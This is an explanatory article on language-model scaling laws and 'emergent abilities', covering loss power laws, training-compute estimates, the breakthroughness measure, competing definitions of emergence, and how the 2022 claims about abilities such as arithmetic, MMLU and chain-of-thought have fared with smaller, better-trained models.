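# Emergent abilities and the prediction of AI capabilities from scale

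## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave open?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. These predictions improve regularly enough as developers make the model bigger and train it on more text that researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to small models and estimate how well a much larger one will predict text. A scaling law does not predict whether the larger model will be able to add numbers, pass a law exam or find a flaw in a piece of software. On some tasks, models score no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, when the score rises steeply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) used the term "emergent" for an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Researchers have argued ever since over whether the jumps are real and whether anyone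 can predict them.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are common words and fragments of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Their dataset of about 16 billion words came to 23 billion tokens, or roughly 1.4 tokens per word.

At each position in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine those probabilities. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next.

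The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model's loss is the average over many tokens. If a model gave the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 50%, 10% and 80%, their losses would be 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, and the average would be 1.07. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. Losses are comparable only if they are calculated on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

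The loss that scaling laws predict is an average over every token in the text, including commas, the endings of stock phrases, and the rare token that completes a sum correctly.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For a standard language model with N parameters and D training tokens, researchers estimate it as

C ≈ 6ND

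Kaplan and colleagues derived the factor of 6 by counting operations. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which adds four per parameter. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2×10¹⁰ = 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives about 3.2×10²³ FLOP.

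The shortcut leaves out some computation, mainly the part that grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a detailed count for six models and found the detailed figure between 1% lower and 10% higher. That is close enough for curves that span many powers of ten. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, still applies the formula with one common adjustment, which is to count only the active parameters in N for mixture-of-experts models, where only part of the network works on any given token. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the training compute of the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times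 as much as GPT-3.

### The power law for loss

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, wrote the law in the form that most later work has followed. With model size as the measure of scale, it reads

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale because text is never perfectly predictable. The second term is the reducible loss. Researchers fit the constants N₀ and α to the losses of models they have already trained. The exponent α sets how fast the reducible loss shrinks, since every tenfold increase in N multiplies that loss by 10^−α.

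With invented values of L∞ = 1.7, N₀ = 100 million and α = 0.3, each tenfold increase in model size cuts the reducible loss almost exactly in half, because 10^−0.3 ≈ 0.501.

| Parameters | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 billion | 0.25 | 1.95 |
| 100 billion | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| 1 trillion | 0.06 | 1.76 |

The total loss improves by less at each step, though it follows the same rule throughout. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the reducible loss falls along a straight line, which researchers extend to forecast the loss of a bigger model.

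The early fits for language were simpler and had smaller exponents. Kaplan and colleagues included no floor and found α of about 0.076 for model size, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by 5% and a tenfold increase cut it by 16%. Their fits held across six orders of magnitude in model size and eight in compute. Henighan and colleagues could not estimate the floor for language, even with data from the largest models of the time.

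Hoffmann and colleagues, with more than 400 trained models to draw on, could. They also gave the data a term of its own:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Two DeepMind models of similar training compute show how the formula works. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so the formula gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, a loss of about 1.99. Most of the reducible part comes from the data term, which means Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text, which gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. The difference in loss looks small, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, an exam of four-option questions in 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

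These laws are fitted to data, and they have been significantly wrong. Kaplan's team concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann's team later found that the two should grow in equal proportion, and that existing large models had been trained on far too little text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the teams also counted parameters differently, since Kaplan's N leaves out the vocabulary-encoding layers that Hoffmann's includes.

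More recent work attributes most of the trouble to insufficient tuning instead. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they could not fit a usable law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. How they counted parameters made little difference. So scaling laws hold even for very small models if they are well tuned, though the researchers warn that small errors compound when one extrapolates far.

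### How a model gets a score on a task

A scaling law of this kind predicts loss. People usually want to know how a model will perform on a downstream task, such as an exam or a set of programming problems, and a task score is determined quite differently from loss.

Researchers usually test a model fresh from pretraining with a few-shot prompt. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reproduces the standard illustration. The prompt starts with an instruction to translate English to French, gives a few solved examples ("sea otter" with "loutre de mer", "peppermint" with "menthe poivrée"), and ends with the word "cheese". The most likely continuation is the answer. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. A one-shot prompt has a single example and a zero-shot prompt has only the instruction. A model's score depends on which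 kind of prompt is used. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, the model answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to score tasks with a fixed set of answers. The evaluator takes the probability the model gives to each option as a continuation of the prompt. Suppose these are 2%, 3%, 1% and 4% for options A to D, with the remaining 90% on continuations that are not among the options. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they become 20%, 30%, 10% and 40%. D has the highest probability, so it counts as the model's answer. If the correct answer is B, accuracy on this question is zero, just as it would be if B had received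 1%.

The Brier score keeps more of the detail. It is the sum of the squared differences between the four probabilities and the correct values (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. In the example it is 0.70, slightly better than the 0.75 of a model that gives every option equal probability.

On four-option questions, random guessing scores 25% on average, which is called the chance level. Scores from guessing vary more around that average when the test is small. On 100 such questions, random guessing will score between 17% and 33% about 95% of the time, so a model's score of 30% may be due to guessing alone.

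Other tasks require the model to write out its own answer, so chance-level accuracy is close to zero. A common metric, exact match, gives credit only if the whole answer is correct. For 348 + 571, "919" earns full marks and "918" earns none. Researchers have disputed whether this strictness creates some of the jumps.

### Pretrained models and post-training

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may well produce another question, because questions often appear in lists. The assistants the public uses have also gone through post-training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned scientific assessment, describes the main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones,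 based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

This matters for prediction because the classical laws cover only pretraining. Post-training can shift task scores substantially while pretraining compute stays the same (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more compute while they answer. Papers also differ in whether they count reinforcement learning as part of training compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) includes an estimate of it in its totals, covering the compute used both to generate practice answers and to learn from them. *Limite 1B* leaves it out for its own model. Two models with the same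 reported compute may therefore have been trained rather differently.

### Smooth loss and abrupt abilities

In February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's general performance is predictable from scale, while particular abilities can appear without warning. They saw these claims as compatible because any one task is a tiny part of what a model can output. Performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly, much as the weather on a given day is harder to forecast than the average for the season.

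Their clearest example was the addition of three-digit numbers by GPT-3 models of different sizes. Every model below 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80%. Between those last two models, the formula that Henighan and colleagues fitted for language implies a fall in loss of only about 17%. A forecaster could not have predicted the jump in accuracy from that figure.

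The other two examples are weaker. On MMLU, the Gopher models below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, barely above chance, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. But the largest model is more than 40 times the size of those smaller ones, so these scores can't show how sudden the rise was. The third example is a set of Google models that write short programs. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size, after growing very little over the previous hundredfold increase. Based only on their own experience, the authors say such jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are "not especially rare".

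*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) still starts from an observation first made about earlier models, that average loss can follow a smooth curve while performance on individual tasks improves, levels off or gets worse with scale.

A developer can forecast the loss of a large training run before paying for it, but customers pay for what the model can do. Economists and governments also need to know more than the loss, which Schaeffer and colleagues point out is hard to translate into effects on jobs or harm to society. A safety team needs to know whether the next model will be able to do something dangerous that the present one cannot, and testing the present one may not reveal this.

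## What is an emergent ability?

Scientists and philosophers had used the word "emergence" for about a century before AI researchers adopted it, without agreeing on what it meant. AI researchers usually trace the idea to *More Is Different* (1972), in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that psychology is more than applied biology, and biology more than applied chemistry. A scientist can know every law that governs the parts of a system and still be unable to work out what a very large number of those parts will do together. For instance, the laws of physics are the same at every point in space, yet the atoms in a crystal settle at particular, regularly spaced points. Physicists call this broken symmetry, and Anderson used it to explain how a difference in quantity can become a difference in kind.

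The article never uses the word "emergence", as McKenzie points out in *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences. McKenzie calls a property emergent if the whole system has it and the individual parts do not. The shininess of a piece of gold is emergent because a single gold atom isn't shiny. Mass is not emergent, because the mass of the whole is the sum of the masses of the parts.

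Wei and colleagues began with a general definition adapted from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt: emergence is when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". Under this definition, the change in behavior can be sudden, as when uranium packed densely enough starts a chain reaction, or gradual, as when the people of a growing town take up specialised trades.

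For language models, the term refers more narrowly to abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. This definition compares small models with large ones, whereas Anderson and McKenzie compare a whole with its parts. A small language model is not a part of a large one. It is already a system of perhaps a billion interacting parameters, and by McKenzie's definition it has emergent properties of its own, such as the ability to write a grammatical sentence.

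### Four claims under one name

That definition requires only that the ability be absent below some scale. Wei and colleagues make three more claims about emergent abilities. The first is that scores stay near chance up to a threshold and then rise sharply to well above chance. The second is that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. The third is that pretraining did not explicitly include the task.

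In practice, saying that a small model lacks an ability means that the evaluator could not distinguish its score from chance. A longer test might have revealed a slight ability. How sudden the improvement looks also depends on which model sizes exist. No developer trains a model of every size, so the curve between two tested models is a guess.

Unpredictability is harder to define, because people mean different things by prediction, and McKenzie distinguishes three senses. A property may be unpredictable because a theorist couldn't derive it from knowledge of the parts alone, because nobody forecast it before it was observed, or because the system is chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start make its later course impossible to foresee. Wei and colleagues mean something narrower than any of these. If small models all score at chance, extending the line through their scores gives chance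 for larger models too. This kind of unpredictability follows almost automatically from a flat curve, and it leaves open whether a forecaster who measured something other than the score would have done better.

The claim about training is the weakest of the four, since developers rarely know everything in their training text. Web pages contain many worked sums, so a model that can add may have been trained on many examples of addition. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, found researchers using "emergent properties" in at least four ways. One use covers anything a model learns from its pretraining data, which could just as well be called "learned properties". They also describe a formulation in which a property is emergent even if the developers explicitly trained the model for it, as long as they did not know they were doing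 so. Whether a property is emergent would then depend on how carefully the developers had read their own data.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), kept two of the four claims. They define emergent abilities by sharpness and unpredictability, and dispute only that abilities in that sense exist. This choice matters because, even if every jump were a product of the scoring, a large model would still get most sums right where a small one gets nearly all of them wrong.

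### Breakthroughness and linearity

Whether a curve is sharp need not be left to the eye. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models, came with two measures of how a score changes with scale. Linearity is high when the score improves steadily. Breakthroughness is high when it barely moves and then leaps. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduce the formula for breakthroughness, which they call the emergence score. If y₁, y₂, … are the scores of a series of models in order of size, then

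B = sign × (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

The sign is positive if the highest score belongs to a larger model than the lowest score does, and negative if performance got worse with scale. The numerator is the total change in score, and the denominator is the size of a typical change from one model to the next.

Take two invented series of six models on a test with ten answer options, where chance level is 10%.

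| Series | Scores (%) | Steps | Total change | Typical step | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 10, 22, 33, 45, 58, 70 | 12, 11, 12, 13, 12 | 60 | 12 | 5 |
| Abrupt | 10, 11, 10, 12, 13, 70 | 1, −1, 2, 1, 57 | 60 | 1 | 60 |

Both series start at chance and end at 70%, but the abrupt one scores twelve times higher because the denominator uses the median of the squared steps. In the abrupt series the squared steps are 1, 1, 4, 1 and 3,249. Their median is 1, so the one enormous step has no effect on the denominator. If the denominator used the mean instead, that step would dominate it. The score would then favor steady progress, with 5.0 for the smooth series and 2.4 for the abrupt one.

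The measure has some awkward properties. Its value depends on how many models someone tested, since a perfectly even climb through n models always gets n − 1. It also depends heavily on the size of the small steps in the flat stretch. If the first four steps of the abrupt series had been a tenth as large, B would have been about 600, though the jump would not look ten times more abrupt on a graph. If most of the steps are zero, as happens when several small models get nothing right under exact match, the formula divides by zero. The formula also uses only the order of the model sizes, so four models of nearly equal size followed by one a thousand times larger will produce a high B from a perfectly steady trend.

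This makes any cut-off somewhat arbitrary. Schaeffer and colleagues treated a result as emergent only when B exceeded 100, according to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's survey of the field, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). Berti and colleagues find that too strict and suggest that values between 20 and 100 might qualify. They give the example of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The last step looks like a jump, but the steps are 5, 10 and 70, the typical step is 10, and B is only 85/10 = 8.5. They are right that a cut-off of 100 would miss this example, but a cut-off low enough to catch it would also include series with no jump, such as ten models improving in a straight line, for which B is 9. Schaeffer and colleagues treat a high B as only suggestive, and checked their results against abilities labelled by hand.

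### The objection from complex-systems research

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a jump in a curve has little to do with emergence as other sciences understand it. They require at least a new and simpler description of the system that predicts its behaviour without the underlying details. For example, an engineer can work out how water will flow from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without knowing the position of any molecule. The counterpart in a language model would be a small number of internal variables that explain how the model does a task without reference to its billions of parameters.

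On this view, suddenness is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A half-written computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the final loop, but Krakauer and colleagues say that this jump in performance does not make the improvement emergent. Similarly, McKenzie explains that the density of water changes abruptly when it boils, yet liquid and gas differ only in degree, and adjusting pressure as well as temperature can turn one into the other without an abrupt change. Glass is an example of emergence without suddenness, since it acquires its new properties gradually as it cools.

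Krakauer and colleagues accept one example from outside language models: a convolutional network, a type mostly used on images, whose internal encoding changed in kind as its performance improved. Among the claims about language models, they find those about internal models of the world the most suggestive. Their example is OthelloGPT, a network of the same type as a language model, and it involves no increase in scale. Researchers trained it only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which would be a simpler description of the data that the network found for itself. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even about this example. Another study concluded that the "board" was closer to a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves.

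They give five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- Adding more components produces a new organisation that a simpler description can capture.
- The system changes abruptly into such an organisation, as at a phase transition.
- The model compresses information internally and makes use of the compressed form.
- It develops a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
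- What it learned on one task lets it solve different ones.

"At least some" is loose enough that two researchers could apply the list to the same model and disagree. The demand for evidence from inside the network is firmer. Krakauer and colleagues use the term "knowledge-out" emergence for cases like a crystal, where complex structure comes from simple parts that follow simple rules. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training feeds it an enormous amount of human text and adjusts every parameter individually. Its impressive behaviour may then reflect what was in the text, so behaviour alone can't show that the network has reorganised itself.

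Berti and colleagues adopt this standard by asking whether some simple internal circuit tracks the ability, whether altering the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit explains the behaviour without the details of individual weights. Nobody has tried to answer these questions for most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

Havlík (2025) makes a related philosophical criticism in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, calling Wei and colleagues' definition "too phenomenological" because it describes shifts on a graph and ignores what happens inside the network. If developers had only ever built large models, nobody could say that an ability was missing from small ones, so no ability would count as emergent, even though the abilities and their causes would be the same. The example shows that "emergent" in this sense describes a relation between models, which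 nobody could establish by examining only one.

The two critiques differ on what would show that an ability is emergent. Krakauer and colleagues think the evidence for emergence in language models is incomplete until someone identifies the internal mechanism, and they would count a compact circuit that fully explained an ability as evidence of emergence. Havlík thinks the abilities are already emergent because nobody can derive them from the activity of individual neurons, and doubts that a more detailed mechanical account would change this.

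For explaining how models work, a definition of "emergent" based on mechanism is the better one, but it is less useful for forecasting. A developer who finds a representation of the board inside a model still does not know at what size accuracy will rise. And a steep rise in the ability to exploit software flaws would concern a safety team whatever its internal cause. "Breakthrough" is a more neutral term for the steep rise itself, since it implies nothing about the cause.

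### Where the definitions disagree

Suppose that the smooth series in the table came from a task nobody thought to test until the largest model was in use. The smallest model is at chance and the larger ones are not, so the ability fits the one-sentence definition of Wei and colleagues. They did not intend this, since they say in a public discussion of their paper, quoted by Havlík, that many abilities arise smoothly with scale and are not emergent. The ability is not emergent for Schaeffer and colleagues either, because it did not appear sharply. It still surprised everyone, but running the task on the smaller models would have prevented the surprise. With the abrupt series, running the task on the first five models would have revealed almost nothing.

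Suppose a forecaster uses a finer measurement than the score and correctly predicts the model size at which the abrupt series will jump. The ability is still emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition, because the smaller models lack it and extrapolating their scores would still have failed. Under Schaeffer and colleagues' definition it is no longer emergent, because the jump was predictable. Under that definition, an ability could stop being emergent when someone published a better forecasting method, even if the models had not changed. Physicists do not use the word this way. McKenzie lists several emergent states of matter that theorists predicted before anyone had made them, including Bose-Einstein condensates in dilute gases. It seems better to treat unpredictability as a fact about the forecasting methods available at a given time than as a property of the ability.

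Wei and colleagues' definition is hardest to apply when small models can gain an ability through different training. They concede that the threshold is not fixed and that better data may lower it. It also varies among the models they survey. Arithmetic performance began to rise sharply at about 2×10²² FLOP in the GPT-3 family and at about 10²³, five times as much, in Google's LaMDA. Instruction following is a harder case for the definition. In one study, fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and improved it only at around 100 billion. Soon afterwards, another team produced the behaviour in smaller models with a different architecture. Rogers and Luccioni therefore call the definition questionable when smaller models can achieve the same behaviour.

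The definition still works if "smaller models" means smaller models of the same family, trained with the same recipe and data. But then "this ability emerges at 100 billion parameters" applies only to one way of building models at one time, and a 10-billion-parameter model trained on better data might still have the ability. Du and colleagues propose a different solution, defining emergence by pretraining loss instead of size.

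## Which abilities were called emergent, and did the claims hold up?

For each ability in their 2022 catalogue, Wei and colleagues listed the smallest model known to have it and the compute used to train that model. The table shows seven of the best-known entries.

| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3×10²² |
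| MMLU (exam questions) | Chinchilla, GPT-3, Gopher | 70, 175 and 280 billion | 3–5×10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite a common falsehood) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0×10²³ |
| Word in Context (word meanings) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5×10²⁴ |
| Chain-of-thought prompting on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3×10²³ |
| Following instructions after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3×10²³ |
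| Calibration by self-evaluation | Anthropic's models | 52 billion | 2.6×10²³ |

The last three are techniques. Wei and colleagues counted a technique as emergent if it had no effect or lowered performance until the model was large enough. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt leads the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In calibration by self-evaluation, the model answers a question and then estimates the probability that its answer is correct.

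The listed sizes are approximate because there were large gaps between the models tested. Gopher had no model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, so the TruthfulQA entry means only that the smaller one failed and the larger one succeeded. Chinchilla had a gap from 7.1 to 70 billion, PaLM from 62 to 540 billion, and Anthropic's series from 12 to 52 billion.

### The Word in Context episode

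In the Word in Context test, the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" might appear in one sentence about a river and another about a loan. Guessing gets half the questions right. With one example in the prompt, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla did better than guessing at any size.

GPT-3's developers suspected that its design made it worse at comparing two sentences. The model processes text in one direction, so it can interpret each word using only the words before it, but comparing sentences might also require using the words after it. They suggested training a bidirectional model of about the same size.

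Google's PaLM also processes text in one direction. Its 62-billion-parameter version, which took about as much compute as GPT-3, scored near chance. The 540-billion version took nearly nine times as much compute and scored clearly above chance. Both were trained on the same 780 billion tokens, so they differed mainly in number of parameters. This is fairly strong evidence that the proposed switch to a bidirectional model was unnecessary, though such a model might still have passed the test at GPT-3's size. The flat scores across every GPT-3 and Chinchilla model were not a permanent limit.

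### Smaller models on the same abilities

Wei and colleagues reported a threshold on MMLU and suggested that a model might have to be above it to answer knowledge questions on so many subjects, at least if the model couldn't look things up. Within a year this turned out to be false. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reported a score of 46.9% for a 13-billion-parameter model, three points above the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. By the 6ND formula, training LLaMA-13B took 7.8×10²² FLOP, a quarter of GPT-3's total. The most obvious change was that LLaMA-13B was trained on a trillion tokens of text, more than three times as many as GPT-3.

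The amount of training text can't be the whole explanation. The smallest LLaMA model (6.7 billion parameters) and the smallest PaLM model (8 billion) were trained with almost the same compute, about 4×10²² FLOP, but LLaMA scored 35.1% on MMLU and PaLM scored 25.4%, which is chance level. They were trained on somewhat different numbers of tokens, and their data and design also differed, so the scores alone aren't enough to determine which of these differences mattered. Post-training also mattered. Google's Flan-T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, reached 55.1% after fine-tuning on instructions.

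Developers have since taken the first of these changes much further. Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models far past the most efficient point for training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), because a small model takes less compute to run. The smallest model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has 2.3 billion parameters, or 5 billion including large lookup tables. It scores 67.4% on MMMLU, a translation of MMLU into other languages. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.5% on the English original. The comparison slightly favors the small model, because it writes out its reasoning before answering and Chinchilla did not.

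The 2022 catalogue already contained evidence against a threshold of 13 billion parameters for arithmetic, apart from the dispute over how GPT-3's sums should be scored. When researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad", the technique began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, about a three-hundredth of the size at which GPT-3 began to manage three-digit sums. Wei and colleagues also noted that a separate BIG-Bench arithmetic task emerged at 1 billion parameters. Today the smallest Gemma 4 model solves 37.5% of the 2026 problems from AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, without a calculator or other tools, so it can almost certainly add three-digit numbers.

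The chain-of-thought threshold fell in a similar way. One early sign was Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. The extra text was about 5% of the size of PaLM's original training data. On MATH, a set of school mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva scored 14.1%, while the 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 8.8%.

By 2025 there were reasoning models with fewer than a billion parameters. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) describes one with 950 million that scores 15.5 on AIME, where two larger models with fully public training data score 0.6 and 0.3. Its developers pretrained it on 4.2 trillion tokens, drawn from a carefully chosen set of about 2 trillion, and then post-trained it. Pretraining took 2.4×10²² FLOP, less than a fifth of the LaMDA figure in the table. The original claim was that prompting for intermediate steps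 beats asking for the answer directly only in large models. This result doesn't quite test that claim, because developers now train models to reason in steps, so the ability no longer depends on the prompt.

A small model can take as much compute to train as a much larger one. *MobileLLM-R1* compares its model with Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters and a pretraining corpus of 36 trillion tokens. If Qwen3-0.6B saw the whole corpus once, its training took 1.3×10²³ FLOP, the same as the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA, which is more than a hundred times larger. *MobileLLM-R1* reports that its own model matches or beats Qwen3-0.6B on several reasoning tests with about a fifth of that compute, which suggests that the choice of data and the rest of the training recipe made the difference.

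The claim about instruction following was the first to fail. Smaller models soon showed the ability, starting with T5 models of 11 billion parameters, whose architecture has a separate part for reading the prompt and usually gains more from fine-tuning. Then OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and people rated the 1.3-billion-parameter version's answers above those of much larger models. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, the smallest Gemma 4 model now scores 94.6% and the largest 98.9%. On IFBench, a harder test, they score 38% and 76%.

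The result on TruthfulQA depends on the version of the test. Gopher's jump occurred on multiple-choice questions. Wei and colleagues classified the BIG-Bench version as a task on which models beat chance but larger ones did no better than smaller ones. Touvron and colleagues had models write answers and used other trained models to judge them. The share of truthful answers rose from 33% for the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to 57% for the one with 65 billion, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 28%. Free answers have no chance level, so these scores don't test the Gopher result directly, but they suggest that Gopher's 280 billion parameters are a poor guide to how large a truthful model has to be.

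The calibration claim, the narrowest of the seven, is that self-evaluation works better than reading off the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. This was true only of the largest model in one series, and a single success can't establish where a threshold lies.

### The BIG-Bench tasks

Tasks from BIG-Bench make up about half of the 137 abilities in the catalogue. Two of the paper's authors sorted all 210 tasks by hand, according to how scores changed with scale:

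| Pattern | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 58 |
| Chance, then a rise with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 |
| Chance, then a rise only with PaLM | 42 |
| Chance for every model | 45 |
| None of these | 40 |

Before PaLM, 87 tasks would have looked out of reach, but PaLM models performed above chance on 42 of them. Size was only part of the reason. On 14 of those 42 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM succeeded where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA had failed, despite using less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM had better data, with more code and more languages, and that splitting numbers into single digits may have helped. Testing each difference separately would have cost too much.

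The 45 tasks on which every model was at chance included sudoku, finding checkmate in one move and writing Python programs. The clearest record of later results on these tasks comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that each selected task had to have a human baseline that the best model had not beaten and answers that were easy to mark. Six of the 45 met these conditions: multi-step arithmetic, navigation, formal fallacies, spotting translation errors, tracking shuffled objects, and a logic puzzle about who is lying.

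*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard by early 2025. If all six tasks had still been at chance, the average could not have passed 87%, even with perfect scores on the other 17. Some of the progress may have come from shortcuts that certain tasks allowed. For example, in a task that asked models to name a shape from drawing commands, three line commands always meant a triangle.

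BIG-Bench Hard leaves out the other 39 tasks, so later progress on them is harder to trace. Progress is clear in programming, where the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model scores 80% on LiveCodeBench, a later and separate test. But success on a related test doesn't prove that models can now do every task on the 2022 list.

Kazemi and colleagues replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill, and kept revising the new tasks until two strong models both scored below 70% on each. Flat results reappeared, with 11 of the 12 models tested scoring 1.5% or less, about the same as guessing, on a task that requires tracking many objects as their properties change. The other model, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, scored 56.5%. Some very low scores on the benchmark came from models that ran out of room to finish their reasoning and began producing nonsense, so a score near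 zero did not always mean that a model lacked a workable approach.

Their results also include a model made by distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. This 32-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek R1, gained much of R1's ability at multi-step arithmetic but almost none of its ability to count objects in a long list. It scored 36% on the new arithmetic task, against 46.5% for R1 and 1.5% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. On the counting task, it scored 4% and R1 scored 76.5%.

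The best general-purpose model in early 2025 averaged 23.9% across the whole benchmark, and o3-mini averaged 54.2%. *ReSyn* (2026) found that many smaller models still scored near chance. One model with about 7 billion parameters did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer to each task, and further training on automatically generated puzzles brought its successor to only 14.3%. In July 2026, the Gemma 4 model with 2.3 billion parameters scored 21.9%, close to the best general-purpose model of early 2025, and the one with 12 billion scored 53%, close to o3-mini.

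### Size within one family

Small models have caught up with the large models of a few years earlier but still trail large models built in the same way. The Gemma 4 scores (in per cent) show the size of this gap. The last column is for difficult tasks that a model carries out by typing commands on a computer.

| Parameters | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | AIME 2026 | Terminal Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
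| 2.3 billion | 21.9 | 37.5 | 3 |
| 4.5 billion | 33.1 | 42.5 | 8 |
| 12 billion | 53.0 | 77.5 | 18 |
| 31 billion | 74.4 | 89.2 | 36 |

These models differ in some details of design, and none of the columns has the flat stretch and sudden jump that made the 2022 results striking, but the larger models still clearly do better. Size also clearly mattered in 2022, when PaLM's MMLU score rose from chance at 8 billion parameters to 53.7% at 62 billion, with the same number of training tokens. Answering questions in Persian required both PaLM's training data and a model of 62 billion parameters, since GPT-3 failed despite being larger, as did the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, which had the data.

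The observation that small models failed where larger ones of the same family succeeded has held up well, but the idea that an ability needs a particular number of parameters has not. The sizes in the 2022 table are best read as upper limits on the number needed. Wei and colleagues conceded that thresholds can move, though their suggestion about MMLU came close to assuming a fixed one.

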